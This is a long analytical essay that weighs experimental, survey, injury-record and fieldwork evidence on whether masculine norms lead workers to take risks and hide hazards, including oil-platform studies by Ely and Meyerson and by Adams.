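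Men who asked for more help were rated less competent, with a coefficient of −0.44 on seven-point scales, while the coefficient for women was zero. The trips involved bad weather and a real possibility of injury, so they resembled dangerous work more than most laboratory studies do. But the organisers randomly assigned the leadership, not the requests for help, so less capable men may have asked for more help because they needed it.

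In an experiment by Rosette and colleagues, 255 undergraduates read about Chris Bennett, a manager at a fictitious company who was meeting colleagues about a large client's problem. Each student read one version, in which Bennett was either "Mr." or "Ms." and either asked for help or did not. On average, students rated Bennett's competence 4.39 out of 7 when Bennett asked for help and 4.84 otherwise. The penalty for asking depended on Bennett's gender (*p* = 0.03), though the effect was small (*r* = 0.14, where 1 is the maximum). Whether Bennett's leadership style was collaborative or directive made no significant difference.

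In a second experiment, with 103 students, Bennett worked either at an IT firm where 80 per cent of the staff were men or at a retail firm where 80 per cent were women. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Leadership Style That Can Make Men Look Inferior* reports that the female Bennett received the same rating whether or not she asked for help, and that the pattern was the same at both firms.

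This result supports the idea that men are penalized for asking, but it gives less support to the idea that a masculine workplace causes the penalty. If the local norm were responsible, the penalty should have been larger at the IT firm. However, the experiment had eight versions of the story and only about 13 readers for each, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The students were also outsiders imagining a workplace, so they may have applied their own expectations of men.

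Rosette and colleagues also compared two explanations for why the male Bennett lost standing: that asking for help made him look weak, and that it made him look unlike a typical leader. The ratings supported the second. A crew could therefore still regard a foreman as manly but think less of him for asking for advice, because they expect foremen to know the answer. A junior fitter, whom nobody expects to know everything, might not lose as much standing.

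Men may be penalized for speaking up for their team as well as for asking for help. Bosak, Kulich and colleagues had 149 professionals assess promotion candidates whose performance reviews described them as speaking up either for themselves or for their team. The professionals saw the men who had spoken up for their team as less competent and were more willing to dismiss them. Someone who reports a hazard is often speaking up for coworkers too, though people may react differently to a warning about a loose scaffold than to a request for better resources.

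*The social consequences of voice* (McClean, Martin and colleagues, 2018) provides the most direct evidence on warnings, from an experiment and a three-wave field study. People who suggested improvements (promotive voice) gained status among their peers and were then more likely to emerge as leaders, with men gaining the most. Warning about problems (prohibitive voice) brought no such gain.

So an ambitious man would gain more standing by suggesting a new type of valve than by pointing out that the old one leaks. That gives him a reason to prefer suggestions to warnings, but he isn't being punished for a warning if his standing stays the same afterward. It is also unclear whether masculinity explains the difference, since in any workplace a person who warns of a problem may annoy whoever caused it.

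Speaking up can also be unpleasant even if it doesn't change what colleagues think of the speaker. *The social aftershocks of voice* includes a preregistered experiment and a daily study of employees and their coworkers. Promotive voice made people proud, while prohibitive voice made them anxious about where they stood with others. Those who felt anxious tended to avoid company for the rest of the day. Someone who remembers that feeling may keep the next warning to himself, even if his colleagues didn't mind the first.

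### From the laboratory to the crew

A masculine norm can cause accidents through silence or bravado only if several things happen in sequence. The experiments test only some of these steps.

| Link in the chain | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| A threat to manhood upsets men | Good: the strongest effects that Lorenz and colleagues found |
| A threat makes men gamble more | Some, from small or fragile studies (Weaver and colleagues, D'Acunto) |
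| A threat makes men take physical risks | Almost none: the driving simulator used masculine words, not a threat |
| A man who asks for help loses standing | Moderate: two experiments by Rosette and colleagues, using a written story |
| A man who warns of danger loses standing | None: McClean and colleagues found no gain, which is not a loss |
| Fear of losing standing reduces hazard reports | None |
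| Fewer reports or bolder conduct lead to more injuries | None |

Even the better-supported links may not carry over to dangerous work. Most of the participants were students or people recruited online, and the experiments on risk lasted minutes. These experiments may overstate the effect, because a student who bets an extra dollar can lose only that dollar, whereas a roofer who leaves off his harness can die, and fear of falling might easily outweigh his wish to look brave. But they might equally understate it, because a bottle of pink lotion is a much milder threat than months of mockery from men he eats lunch with every day.

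Participants in an experiment are also strangers with no shared history. A man who backs down in front of them loses the good opinion of people he will never see again, and he has no established reputation for courage or good judgement to protect him. An experienced rigger may be able to stop a job without anyone doubting his nerve, but if a newcomer does the same, his coworkers may bring it up for weeks.

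These experiments have a more basic gap, which a larger sample would not close. The experimenters manipulated one man's confidence in his own manhood, or one character's behaviour in a story, but not a masculine norm, which belongs to a group. To manipulate a norm, a company could randomly assign whole crews either to foremen who praise people for stopping work or to foremen who carry on as usual, with the same pay and schedule for all. Inspectors who did not know each crew's assignment could then count the hazards, so that a rise in hazard reports would not be mistaken for a rise in danger.

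## Surveys and injury records: do masculine norms go with more accidents and fewer reports?

Men who conform more closely to masculine norms say they take more risks at work and have more injuries, but they are only slightly more likely to hide accidents. Unlike the laboratory experiments, surveys and injury records cover real jobs and injuries. However, workers are not randomly assigned to crews that prize toughness, so a link between norms and injuries could simply reflect the kind of man who ends up in dangerous work.

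### Conformity, risk-taking and injury

The most direct evidence comes from Austin and Probst's *Masculine Gender Norms and Adverse Workplace Safety Outcomes* (2021), which surveyed 403 workers twice. The first survey measured each worker's conformity to masculine norms and his risk-taking with safety. The second covered his injuries, his accidents, and the extent to which he had left those accidents unreported.

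| Measure | Correlation with masculine norms | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risks with safety | 0.44 | 19% |
| Accidents that workers recognized when prompted | 0.34 | 12% |
| Accidents that workers recalled unprompted | 0.25 | 6% |
| Injuries | 0.30 | 9% |
| Underreporting of accidents | 0.14 | 2% |

The last column is the square of the correlation, which is the share of the differences between workers that masculine norms account for statistically. For underreporting, that share is 2 per cent, and the rest is due to other factors, such as bosses, pay and forgetfulness.

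Two per cent is a very small effect, but not zero. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 54 per cent of the workers with above-average conformity would also be above average for underreporting, compared with 46 per cent of the rest. A manager trying to identify workers who hide accidents would still learn very little from their views on manhood.

The true correlation could be higher, because a man who hides an injury from his foreman to look tough may also leave it off a questionnaire.

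Austin and Probst argue that masculine norms lead men to take risks, and that these risks lead to injuries. In statistical terms, risk-taking is the mediator. For example, a roofer who wants to look tough leaves off his harness and falls. If risk-taking fully explained the link between norms and injuries, then among men who took equal risks, those who cared more about toughness would fall no more often than the others.

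The results fit this pattern. Once the model included risk-taking, masculine norms no longer significantly predicted injuries (coefficient 0.04, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.95 to 1.04), accidents or underreporting. The correlations provide a rough check. Norms correlated at 0.44 with risk-taking, which correlated at 0.60 with injuries. If risk-taking were the only connection between norms and injuries, their correlation should be 0.44 × 0.60, or 0.26, which is close to the 0.30 that Austin and Probst found. For underreporting, the same calculation gives 0.12, and the observed correlation was 0.14.

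But the same results could appear even if masculine norms caused nothing. Thrill-seekers may tend both to endorse masculine norms and to take risks at work. Their masculinity scores would then predict injuries that were caused by the risk-taking, not by the norms. Or men who take risks every day may come to think of themselves as tough. Austin and Probst measured norms and risk-taking in the same survey, so their data cannot show which came first.

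The models also include no measure of how dangerous each job was. A roofer has more opportunities than a clerk to take risks and to fall. If roofers also care more about toughness, then norms, risk-taking and injuries will be correlated even if no roofer skips his harness to look tough.

Another problem is that masculinity questionnaires may count liking risk as part of masculinity. Asking a man whether he enjoys danger and then whether he takes risks at work is partly asking the same question twice.

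Among men who took equal risks, masculine norms did not significantly predict underreporting, though the estimate was imprecise. This is some evidence against the idea that men keep quiet mainly to avoid looking weak, because the norms should then predict underreporting even when risk-taking is equal. Risk-taking did predict underreporting, perhaps because some men are hiding a broken rule rather than a weakness. A man who cut his hand because he had removed the guard from a saw, for example, would have to admit to removing it.

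Austin's (2020) dissertation, *Masculine Gender Norms & Adverse Safety Outcomes*, also drew on two surveys of 403 workers. It reports that the link between masculine norms and risk-taking was stronger among gay men than among straight men. Precarious manhood may explain this, since gay men may face more doubts about their manhood and so have more to prove. But gay men made up about 43 per cent of the sample in the published study, far more than in any ordinary workforce. If the link is stronger among them, the overall correlation of 0.44 probably overstates the link among men in general. Being gay also correlated more strongly with injuries (0.37) than masculine norms did (0.30), possibly because of differences in the men's jobs or in how they joined the study.

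The survey also measured each man's own conformity to masculine norms, not the norms of his crew.

### Do masculine men notice less danger?

Perhaps masculine men don't think they are in danger, and so have no fear to hide. Bauerle tested this in *Injury Risk at Work, Safety Motivation, and the Role of Masculinity* (2012), a survey of 156 men whose jobs involved some physical work. He recruited them through psychology students, who either filled in the survey themselves or sent it to friends and relatives.

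Unlike Austin and Probst, Bauerle measured how dangerous each man's job was, using O*NET, an American database that describes working conditions in about 800 occupations, including exposure to hazardous equipment. He also asked each man how likely he was to get injured compared with his coworkers, and how much he cared about working safely.

Men in more dangerous jobs thought they were more likely to get hurt, and cared slightly more about safety. Masculinity did not predict how much danger a man saw, or weaken the link between the danger of his job and the danger he saw. Bauerle had expected masculine men in dangerous jobs to underestimate their risk.

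Bauerle found that highly masculine men who thought they were likely to get hurt were more motivated to work safely, while perceived risk made little difference to less masculine men. He had expected masculine men to respond less to perceived risk. The pattern reversed for the danger of the job itself, which made little difference to highly masculine men's motivation.

One possible explanation for both results is that masculine men ignore their job's general reputation for danger but take notice when they think they are likely to get hurt themselves. If so, showing a crew the frayed rope they are about to use might work better than telling them that rigging is dangerous. But Bauerle arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and 156 men is a small sample for testing whether one factor alters the effect of another.

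Bauerle's question about risk was also flawed, because a miner who thinks mining is extremely dangerous could truthfully answer that he is no more likely to get hurt than the miner next to him. The masculinity scale measured only attitudes to danger, and Bauerle had no data on accidents or hazard reports. His survey gives little support to the idea that masculine men fail to see danger, but it cannot show that they see it clearly and keep quiet about it.

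### Norms at the mine site

Rubin, Giacomini and colleagues (2020) came closer to studying a group's norms in *Identifying safety culture & safety climate variables that predict reported risk-taking*. They surveyed Australian coal miners twice, on average ten months apart, and 233 miners in production, maintenance and similar jobs completed both surveys. About 95 per cent were men.

The miners said how often in the past two months they had taken major and minor risks, on purpose and by accident. About 80 per cent admitted taking some, though the average answer was close to "almost never". Rubin and colleagues then tested whether 15 features of the miners and their work predicted risk-taking in the second survey, after allowing for risk-taking in the first.

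Only two factors predicted how much risk-taking miners later reported. Younger miners reported more, even after Rubin and colleagues allowed for years in the industry. So did miners who had agreed that, at their site, attitudes to safety were poor, people often ignored safety procedures, and unsafe risk-taking was common.

None of these statements mentions masculinity, and the study did not measure it in any other way. Rubin and colleagues suggest that risk-taking might be part of the norm for young men, but they did not test this. Miners may ignore procedures to look brave, or because following them slows production. An earlier British study, which Rubin and colleagues describe, linked coal miners' risk-taking to time pressure from being paid by output and to pressure from workmates to be productive. Either pressure could create a norm of taking risks even if the miners did not care about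 seeming manly.

Rubin and colleagues found that the effect of site norms remained after they allowed for safety training and direct pressure from the work team to take risks, but it was small (β = 0.14, *p* = 0.03). They did not include time pressure or management's commitment to safety in the same analysis, so poor management could still explain both the norms and the risks.

The study's second survey makes it possible to test whether perceived norms predict later risk-taking and whether risk-taking predicts later perceptions of norms. Miners who thought their site had poor norms took more risks later. Miners who took more risks also tended to think later that their site had poor norms, but this result narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.059). A miner who cuts corners may wrongly assume that everyone does, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. The two results are too similar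 to show which came first.

Most of the miners also worked at two sites, 78 at one open-cut mine and 72 at one underground mine, so some of what looks like the effect of a site's norms must reflect differences between miners at the same site. Two men at the same mine may disagree about its norms because they work on different crews, or because one has a gloomier view of his workmates.

Chance is another possible explanation. Even if nothing had any effect, 15 independent tests at the usual threshold would have a 54 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive and a 17 per cent chance of producing two or more. Rubin and colleagues described their analysis as exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. Most people who answered the first survey also did not complete the second, and those who did may have been unusually interested in safety.

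Rubin and colleagues had also hoped to study accidents and near misses, but 77 per cent of miners in the second survey said they had had none in the past two months, which left too little variation to analyse. The researchers suspected that some miners did not trust the survey's promise of anonymity. If so, the answers understated accidents and near misses because miners were reluctant to report them, and the data could not be used to study that reluctance.

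*Byggbranschens Machoindex 2025* (2025), a Swedish index of macho culture in the construction industry, measures masculine norms directly, with statements such as "if you ask for advice, you seem weak" and "if you admit that you don't know the answer, you seem weak". Other statements concern whether colleagues disapprove of taking a few days off and whether workers need to be physically fit to earn respect. The statements closely match three of the norms of a masculinity contest culture: showing no weakness, strength and stamina, and putting work first.

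These statements describe what a workplace rewards, so a cautious worker on a macho site could agree with them without being macho himself. He would score low on Austin and Probst's measure. But a high score on the index would not show that a site had more accidents. To show that, researchers would have to compare each site's answers with its injuries and hazard reports, allowing for how dangerous the work is.

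### Masks as a test outside work

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could study masculinity and caution in people who all faced the same new hazard. A mask is somewhat like a respirator on a building site because both are uncomfortable and everyone can see who is wearing one.

*The Relationship Between Masculinity and Men's COVID-19 Safety Precautions* (Jones and Anderson, 2024) reviewed 11 studies of 3,134 men, most of them American. Across six studies of masks, the pooled correlation was −0.52, so more masculine men tended to be less favourable to masks or less likely to wear them. In three studies of precautions in general, the correlation was −0.18.

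The figure for masks is probably much too high. The review lists a correlation of −0.86 for one of the six studies, *Toxic Mask-ulinity*. A correlation that strong between a five-item toughness scale and a set of questions about masks would be extraordinary, since people do not answer even very similar questions that consistently. The plain average of the six correlations is only −0.33, and it weakens to −0.23 without this study.

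The review's statistics have other problems. The confidence interval it gives for masks, −0.09 to 0.31, does not include its estimate of −0.52. The test statistic, −1.66, would give a *p*-value of about 0.10 in an ordinary two-sided test, not the 0.049 that Jones and Anderson report. For precautions in general, the interval runs from −0.51 to 0.20, which includes zero, meaning no effect.

The six studies also measured different things, and this seems to matter a great deal.

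| What the study measured | Correlations with masculinity |
|---|---|
| Attitudes to masks | −0.40, −0.41, −0.86 |
| Whether men said they wore masks | −0.05, −0.13, −0.14 |

The correlations for attitudes are all much stronger than those for behaviour. Masculinity accounts for at most about 2 per cent of the variation in mask-wearing, about the same as for underreporting in Austin and Probst's study. A man may complain about masks and still wear one, and a roofer may mock harnesses and still clip his on. With only three studies in each group, the contrast could have other causes, such as the different measures of masculinity.

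Whether a man feels he isn't masculine enough may predict his behaviour better than how closely he conforms to masculine norms. The review describes a survey of 749 American men by Sileo and colleagues, in which conformity to these norms was not significantly related to mask-wearing, but men who wished they were more masculine were less likely to wear masks. That wish fits the idea of precarious manhood better than a conformity score does, because a man who feels secure has less to prove.

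Some researchers argue that masks threaten masculinity more than hand-washing does because other people can see them. In an Indonesian study, masculinity correlated at −0.14 with wearing masks and 0.01 with washing hands, as this argument predicts. But the sample included only 112 men, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Men may also skip precautions because they feel safe. Peterson, DiMuccio and colleagues (2026) surveyed 355 American men in April 2020 and again two weeks later. Men who endorsed masculine norms more strongly were more inclined to believe that strength protects against COVID-19. Such a man might go without a mask even where nobody could see him. Bauerle found no comparable effect among men in physical jobs, perhaps because workers who have seen a strong colleague get hurt know that strength does not protect against accidents.

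Masks also had a political meaning that hard hats lack. In one American study in the review, masculinity was associated with negative attitudes to masks among liberal men, but not significantly among conservatives, who disliked masks more overall. The pandemic studies therefore offer some support for a small link between masculinity and avoiding visible precautions, but American politics may have strongly affected its size.

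### Men and women in the same jobs

Injury records avoid some of the problems of questionnaires and cover far more people. They usually include each worker's sex but nothing about norms, so researchers have often compared men with women instead.

In the United States in 2016, men worked 57 per cent of all hours and suffered 93 per cent of fatal injuries at work. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries Charts, 1992–2016* gives rates of 5.8 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers for men and 0.6 for women. This roughly tenfold difference is weaker evidence of male recklessness than it first appears, because men do most of the dangerous jobs, such as logging, roofing and long-distance driving.

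When researchers compare men and women in similar jobs, the difference in injuries often disappears or reverses. *Different approaches and their consequences for addressing the occupational health and safety* cites a review of research on young workers, which found no link between gender and injury after accounting for job characteristics. In several other studies, women had more injuries than men.

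*Associations between employee and manager gender* (Kubo, Cullen and colleagues, 2013) followed 4,967 hourly workers at six American aluminium plants from 2002 to 2007. The company recorded even injuries that needed only first aid, which most employers' databases leave out. Kubo and colleagues allowed for differences between departments and each worker's age, race and time at the company.

They report hazard ratios, which compare women's risk of a first injury at any given time with men's. A ratio of 1 means equal risk.

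| Type of injury | Women's risk relative to men's | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All acute injuries | 1.21 | 1.06 to 1.39 |
| First aid only | 1.31 | 1.14 to 1.52 |
| Serious enough to report to the safety regulator | 0.74 | 0.55 to 1.00 |

Women had more injuries overall, but men had more serious ones. Which group seems to be at greater risk therefore depends on which injuries a researcher counts. About 84 per cent of the first injuries in this study needed only first aid.

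A masculine norm could explain part of this. If men ignore small cuts and bruises, women will appear to have more of them. Men might then also have more serious injuries, because they take more risks or because the hazards that caused the small injuries remain. But the same figures could arise without such a norm. Kubo and colleagues think men's serious injuries probably reflect heavier work, and point out that men and women with the same job title may do very different tasks.

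Women may also actually be injured more often in some jobs. Safety equipment made for men may fit them badly, and they may have had less training or find it harder to get help from male colleagues. Kubo and colleagues cite a study of electric utility workers in which women's injury rate was 1.5 times men's. The difference persisted for more severe injuries, which a greater readiness to report minor injuries would not easily explain.

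Women are not always more likely than men to report injuries. *Characterising the Burden of Work-Related Injuries in South Australia* cites a national survey of workers who had lost work time to an injury. Forty-four per cent of the women had not applied for compensation, compared with 36 per cent of the men. If 100 men and 100 women had such injuries, the records would contain 64 claims from men and 56 from women, and men would seem to have a 14 per cent higher injury rate even though the rates were the same.

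Large databases do not remove this problem. *Piecewise exponential models to assess the influence of job-specific experience*, a study of 81,301 aluminium workers from an overlapping research group, stresses that its data do not depend on self-reports or surveys, but its records still cannot include minor injuries that nobody reports. The paper also lists being female among the risk factors for injury that the group had found earlier.

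Kubo's results for managers suggest how much this might matter. At the plants studied, workers of both sexes had more first-aid injuries in departments with only female managers than in those with only male managers (hazard ratio 1.37). For serious injuries, the ratio was 0.77 and not statistically significant.

This resembles the hospitals Edmondson studied, where units with better leaders recorded more errors, probably because their staff were more willing to admit them. Workers may have felt more comfortable telling a woman about a small burn. Kubo and colleagues suggest another possibility, that many of the women were new to management and recorded minor injuries more conscientiously than experienced managers did. The departments run by women may also have been more dangerous, but neither explanation depends on that.

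Even when men have more injuries, the difference alone doesn't show why. *Determinants of Occupational Injury*, a study of textile workers in Ethiopia, found that men's odds of reporting an injury were about 2.5 times women's, and attributed this to men's greater willingness to take risks. The men might equally have worked with more dangerous machines or been more willing to tell the interviewer about an injury. If the women had been injured more often, as women were at the aluminium plants, someone could have blamed ill-fitting equipment. When researchers choose an explanation after seeing which sex had more injuries, the comparison doesn't test whether masculinity contributed.

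Comparing men and women in the same department may hide the effect of a masculine norm, because mockery of safety gear can endanger both. If such mockery doubled everyone's injury rate in one department, the ratio of women's injuries to men's would stay the same. Kubo and colleagues gave each of the 99 departments in their model its own baseline risk, so the doubling would be counted in that baseline and would not appear in the comparison between the sexes.

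## Fieldwork on offshore oil platforms

Researchers who live with a crew can observe its norms in whom the men respect, what they laugh at, and what happens to someone who asks for help. Oil platforms suit this kind of research because a norm against caution could get people killed there, and because crews eat, sleep and work together for weeks at a time.

Robin Ely of Harvard Business School and Debra Meyerson of Stanford University published the best-known study as a short article in 2008 and a full paper in 2010. They described two platforms in the Gulf of Mexico where men freely admitted fear and mistakes. The company that owned the platforms had cut its accident rate by 84 per cent. This figure is much weaker evidence than it looks that less machismo means fewer accidents, though writers often cite it as proof.

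### Two platforms in the Gulf of Mexico

Ely made her first trip in 2001, expecting to meet tough men. According to Harvard Magazine's *Manhood Reconsidered*, she interviewed some of the workers and then called Meyerson to ask, "Where's the masculinity?!" Many of the men rode Harleys and went hunting, but they readily admitted when they were scared or didn't know something. On a bumpy helicopter ride, one man said, "I don't feel safe", and the others tried to fix the problem instead of mocking him. Another man came back to work a few days after someone shot at his daughter. He told his team about it and asked them to help him stay focused.

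The fieldwork took 19 months. Lee (2013) reports that the researchers visited each platform five times for interviews, and that a woman on their team trained as an entry-level production operator and worked alongside the men for a month. About 90 per cent of the workforce were men, and most of the women worked in housekeeping and catering.

The month of shifts is the strongest part of the method, because it is harder to keep up an act for a month than for an interview. The men may still have behaved more gently in front of a woman from a university. Some may also have been repeating what they had learned to say in years of company training when they called macho behaviour unsafe and unacceptable.

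Ely and Meyerson learned about the old culture from long-serving workers and did not observe it themselves. One worker compared the old foremen to "a pack of lions". A production operator recalled that a man who did not posture could expect ridicule. No Fear of the Future's *Changing corporate gender* (2011), a detailed summary of the 2010 paper, quotes a worker who said that men used to fight for the job of driller, and "the one that was left standing was the driller".

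Such memories may be exaggerated, but newcomers' experiences offer a partial check. Men who arrived from other companies' rigs had to learn to ask for help, follow safety rules and admit mistakes. When one objected that his old company didn't do things this way, a colleague told him to forget everything he knew about where he came from. If the whole industry had already changed, newcomers should have had little to unlearn.

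### What the company changed

The platforms' owner started a safety initiative in the mid-1990s because too many of its workers were getting hurt. Jarrett (2010) explains in *How male oil rig staff learned to lose their machismo* that Ely and Meyerson credit three features of the workplace with changing how the men behaved: collective goals, a task-based definition of competence, and an emphasis on learning.

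The company promoted collective goals with signs such as "no one gets hurt" and "people supporting people". It also backed up these slogans by teaching every worker how to shut the platform down and instructing him to do so if he thought safety required it. Workers who tripped a safety valve and stopped production did not get into trouble, although the stoppages were expensive. Managers also set production goals in relative terms instead of absolute numbers, and workers took this as a sign that safety came before profit.

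Ely and Meyerson surmise that these measures gave the men a sense of shared fate, so that a man who protected his image at the expense of safety would be letting the others down. Stopping work when necessary was also part of each worker's job, so a man who used his authority to shut down did not need to prove that he had prevented an accident.

Competence used to mean toughness, and the industry rewarded "the biggest baddest roughnecks" (roughnecks are the manual workers who handle pipe on the drill floor). A production operator told the researchers that the most respected man on the two platforms was one who knew what he was doing or took the time to find out. Men who behaved too aggressively missed promotion because they discouraged others from speaking up. Mistake Bank's *Roughnecks learn to learn from mistakes* (2011) adds that the company began to judge potential leaders by how well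 they listened and learned.

That change could matter a good deal. In experiments by Rosette and colleagues, men who asked for help lost standing, apparently because they seemed unlike typical leaders. If a company promotes people who ask for help, asking for help becomes typical of its leaders, and the penalty may shrink.

The emphasis on learning produced the "Millionaire Club", in which one platform "honoured" workers whose mistakes had cost the company a million dollars. The name was a joke about an IBM club for successful salespeople. Ely and Meyerson describe membership as "a mark of being human". A newcomer who knows that respected colleagues belong to the club doesn't have to be the first to admit an expensive mistake, so even someone with a high threshold, in Granovetter's terms, may speak.

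The company also looked for causes of errors beyond the person who made them. In one case, an inexperienced worker caused a shutdown by following the advice of a physically intimidating colleague. The analysis led to a team discussion about how men could intimidate others without meaning to, and how to avoid being intimidated. If managers had only disciplined the worker, they would not have learned why he took bad advice.

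GBH's *Invisibilia How Learning to Be Vulnerable Can Make Life Safer* (2016) identifies the company as Shell and focuses on Ursa, a $1.45 billion deepwater platform that Shell began building in 1997. Rick Fox, who was in charge of Ursa, wanted to discuss drilling schedules with Claire Nuer, a leadership consultant, but she told him that his real problem was fear.

Fox had seen something similar at home. He once sent his son Roger to fetch a Phillips head screwdriver. Roger didn't know what that was, but instead of asking, he went to the shop and stood there, stuck.

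Over the next year and a half, more than a hundred oil workers attended sessions at Shell's offices in New Orleans, run by Nuer's company and other groups. The sessions lasted from six in the morning until eleven at night. Men talked about alcoholic parents, failed relationships and going hungry as children. Tommy Chreene, who was known for his toughness, wept over his son's terminal illness, and nobody called him a crybaby. One manager temporarily forgot his own name and had to see a doctor.

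These accounts differ on what the company was trying to do. Lee writes that reducing machismo was not a goal of the safety programme, whereas Nuer's sessions were explicitly about how the men handled their feelings. In CBS News' *What Female Scholars Learned from Oil Rig Macho Men*, Ely says the company "deliberately worked to decouple" leadership from unsafe macho acts, but she also calls the change in how the men saw themselves an unintended consequence. A manager who wanted to copy the result would need to know whether the shutdown authority is enough or whether seventeen-hour days of personal disclosure are also necessary.

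### What the 84 per cent fall can prove

According to Mistake Bank, the fall in accidents took place over 15 years. Lee and GBH both describe it as companywide, so it includes many workers whom Ely and Meyerson never met.

Some later accounts omit this detail. Control Global's *How the building of Shell Oil's ultra-deepwater Ursa platform* says that the Ursa workers achieved an 84 per cent decrease in Shell's accident rate. Ursa's crew could not have done that alone. If a platform employs 1 per cent of a company's workers and has an average accident rate, preventing every accident on board lowers the company's rate by only 1 per cent.

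The 15-year period also began before the mid-1990s initiative. The article with the figure came out in 2008, so the period must have started by 1993. An 84 per cent fall at a steady pace over 15 years means a drop of about 11.5 per cent a year, so the rate would already have been down 39 per cent after four years, in 1997, when Shell had only just begun building Ursa. Most of the fall may instead have come after the initiative, but the single figure for the whole period cannot show this.

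Injuries may also have been falling across the industry. GBH quotes Ely comparing the company's productivity with an industry benchmark, but she gives none for accidents. The table shows how much of the decline industry trends of different sizes could explain for a company whose accident rate starts at 100 and ends at 16.

| Fall in the industry's rate | Company's rate if it only kept pace | Share of the company's 84-point fall that the trend explains | Further fall needed to reach 16 |
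|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0% | 84% |
| 30% | 70 | 36% | 77% |
| 50% | 50 | 60% | 68% |
| 70% | 30 | 83% | 47% |

If the industry halved its accident rate, the industry trend would account for more than half of the company's fall. The company's rate would still be 68 per cent lower than if it had only kept pace with the industry. The trend could explain the whole fall only if the industry had improved as much as the company did.

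Changes in reporting could make the true fall in accidents smaller or larger than the recorded fall. If the share of accidents that the company recorded halved over the period, true accidents fell by 68 per cent. If workers became more open and the share doubled, true accidents fell by 92 per cent. Edmondson's hospital study suggests that a culture like the one Ely saw would increase the number of recorded accidents, so the true fall may be larger than the recorded one, provided that the rest of the company was equally open.

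Even if the initiative caused the entire fall in accidents, that wouldn't show that masculinity had anything to do with it. The company let junior workers stop production, which weakened hierarchy. It did not punish costly mistakes, so people had less reason to fear for their jobs. It also relaxed production goals. Any of these changes could prevent accidents without making the men less macho.

Ely and Meyerson's own account makes this problem worse, because they present the change in masculinity as a by-product of measures to improve safety. If so, the measures could have both made the men gentler and reduced accidents, without the gentleness preventing any injuries. The study's purpose was to show that a company can change how men behave at work, and it is mainly evidence of that. Its evidence that the change saved lives is the accident rate, which has all the difficulties described above.

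Years earlier, Chreene had seen a spinning pipe catch a man by the ankle and kill him. The crew got 15 minutes to mourn. Chreene's explanation is financial ("that hole cost a lot of money"), but a norm of stoicism would also explain the short pause, so it is hard to separate the two causes.

Since both platforms took part in the initiative, the study cannot show what would have happened on a platform without it. If a company introduced such a programme on some platforms a few years before others, researchers could compare injuries between the two groups during those years. To isolate the effect of masculinity, they would also need some platforms with the shutdown authority and no-blame rules but without the emotional workshops.

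Harvard Magazine reported that Ely and Meyerson planned a follow-up survey of a broad sample of oil platforms to test whether certain features of an organisation reduce men's need to look macho. Harvard Business School's page *Robin J. Ely* lists the 2008 and 2010 works but no such survey. It seems never to have been published, unless Meyerson published it without Ely.

It is also unclear how far the findings apply elsewhere. The 2010 paper concludes that if men can "undo gender" on oil platforms, which are among the most macho workplaces in the world, they should be able to do it anywhere. Ely was more cautious in Harvard Magazine, pointing out that platform crews are a captive audience for two weeks at a time and have an unusually good reason to change: "Not dying, not blowing up, not losing legs". Her caution seems right, because the need for change is easy to explain on a platform, even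 if the history of platforms may make men's habits there hard to change.

### Careful men in the North Sea

The sociologist Nicholas Adams found that most men on a North Sea platform he calls Point Delta had become careful without anything like the Ursa workshops. *Four Distinct Cultures of Oilfield Masculinity, but Absent Hegemonic Masculinity* (Adams, 2023) describes his two trips there, in December 2017 and January 2018. He spent 15 days on board and interviewed 35 members of the drilling crews, most of them while they were at work. Before that, he spent a year at the drilling company's head office, where he trained to go offshore.

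Workers described the "North Sea Tigers", who had dominated the oilfield from the 1970s to the 1990s. Tigers fought, drank hard and competed to take the biggest risks. Jim, a supervisor with 39 years offshore, said that raising a safety concern in those days was "taboo". Others had heard of men jumping 80 or 90 feet off the drill pipe without a harness.

George told a story about handling drilling mud when it contained diesel and burned the skin. In the early 1990s the company supplied protective creams, which he used before every shift. A welder asked him whether he was gay. Another man, who went without the creams, developed such bad dermatitis that he could not work even onshore.

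This is unusually direct evidence for the masculinity explanation. The creams took little time to put on, the company provided them free, and no boss had forbidden them, so production pressure, money and hierarchy do not explain why a man would refuse. The insult was explicitly about manhood. But the evidence is one man's memory of events about 25 years earlier, and George kept using the cream despite the insult.

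The men of Point Delta said that the Tigers had mostly gone. They mainly credited the shock of Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform that exploded in July 1988, killing 167 people. New regulations followed, and the HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, dates the main ones to 1993. Spence writes that British offshore safety improved significantly after the disaster (*The influence of organisational typology, strategy, leadership, and psychological forces*, 2020).

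Workers also mentioned automation. Jacob, a senior supervisor, compared the modern drill floor to "the space-ship Enterprise" and said nobody cared any more whether a man could lift a big weight. Automation may have caused both the decline in machismo and any fall in injuries, because machines that make strength unnecessary also keep workers' hands away from moving pipe.

Adams identified four groups, which he names in *Acknowledging multiple 'masculine' organizational identities* (2024). He did not find that one careful masculinity had replaced the Tigers.

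| Group | What being a man meant to them | What this meant for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Familial supervisors | Looking after their team as "offshore dads" | An injury to one of the "lads" was a personal failure |
| Distanced fathers | Providing for a family onshore | An injury or dismissal would stop them providing |
| Respect-based oilmen | Giving and receiving respect | They worked safely and quietly sided with the fathers and supervisors |
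| New Tigers | Strength, confrontation and taking risks | They scorned safety rules and believed that risk had taught them to spot danger |

Tim, a supervisor, said he tried any new job himself before giving it to his team. Jake, a New Tiger, said people went on about safety so much that he had stopped paying attention, and he resented lectures from men who had never done a hard day's work.

Adams objects to the idea that careful men have "undone" their masculinity. He thinks Ely and Meyerson treat any departure from the tough stereotype as giving up being a man, while the men he met thought they were being men in a different way. Sam, a driller, laughed at the "cartoon image" of a huge, muscular, bearded man and thought being a man meant raising his children.

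Part of this dispute is about terminology. Ely and Meyerson also wrote that the Gulf workers had not rejected traditionally masculine traits but did not seem focused on proving they had them. One of them said, "A man is a man when he can think like a woman", which still describes how to be a man.

Ely argues, though, that men become safer when they have less to prove, while Adams argues that they still have something to prove and do it by keeping themselves and others safe. A man on Point Delta could still lose his standing as a man, as the theory of precarious manhood predicts, but a supervisor lost it when one of his team got hurt.

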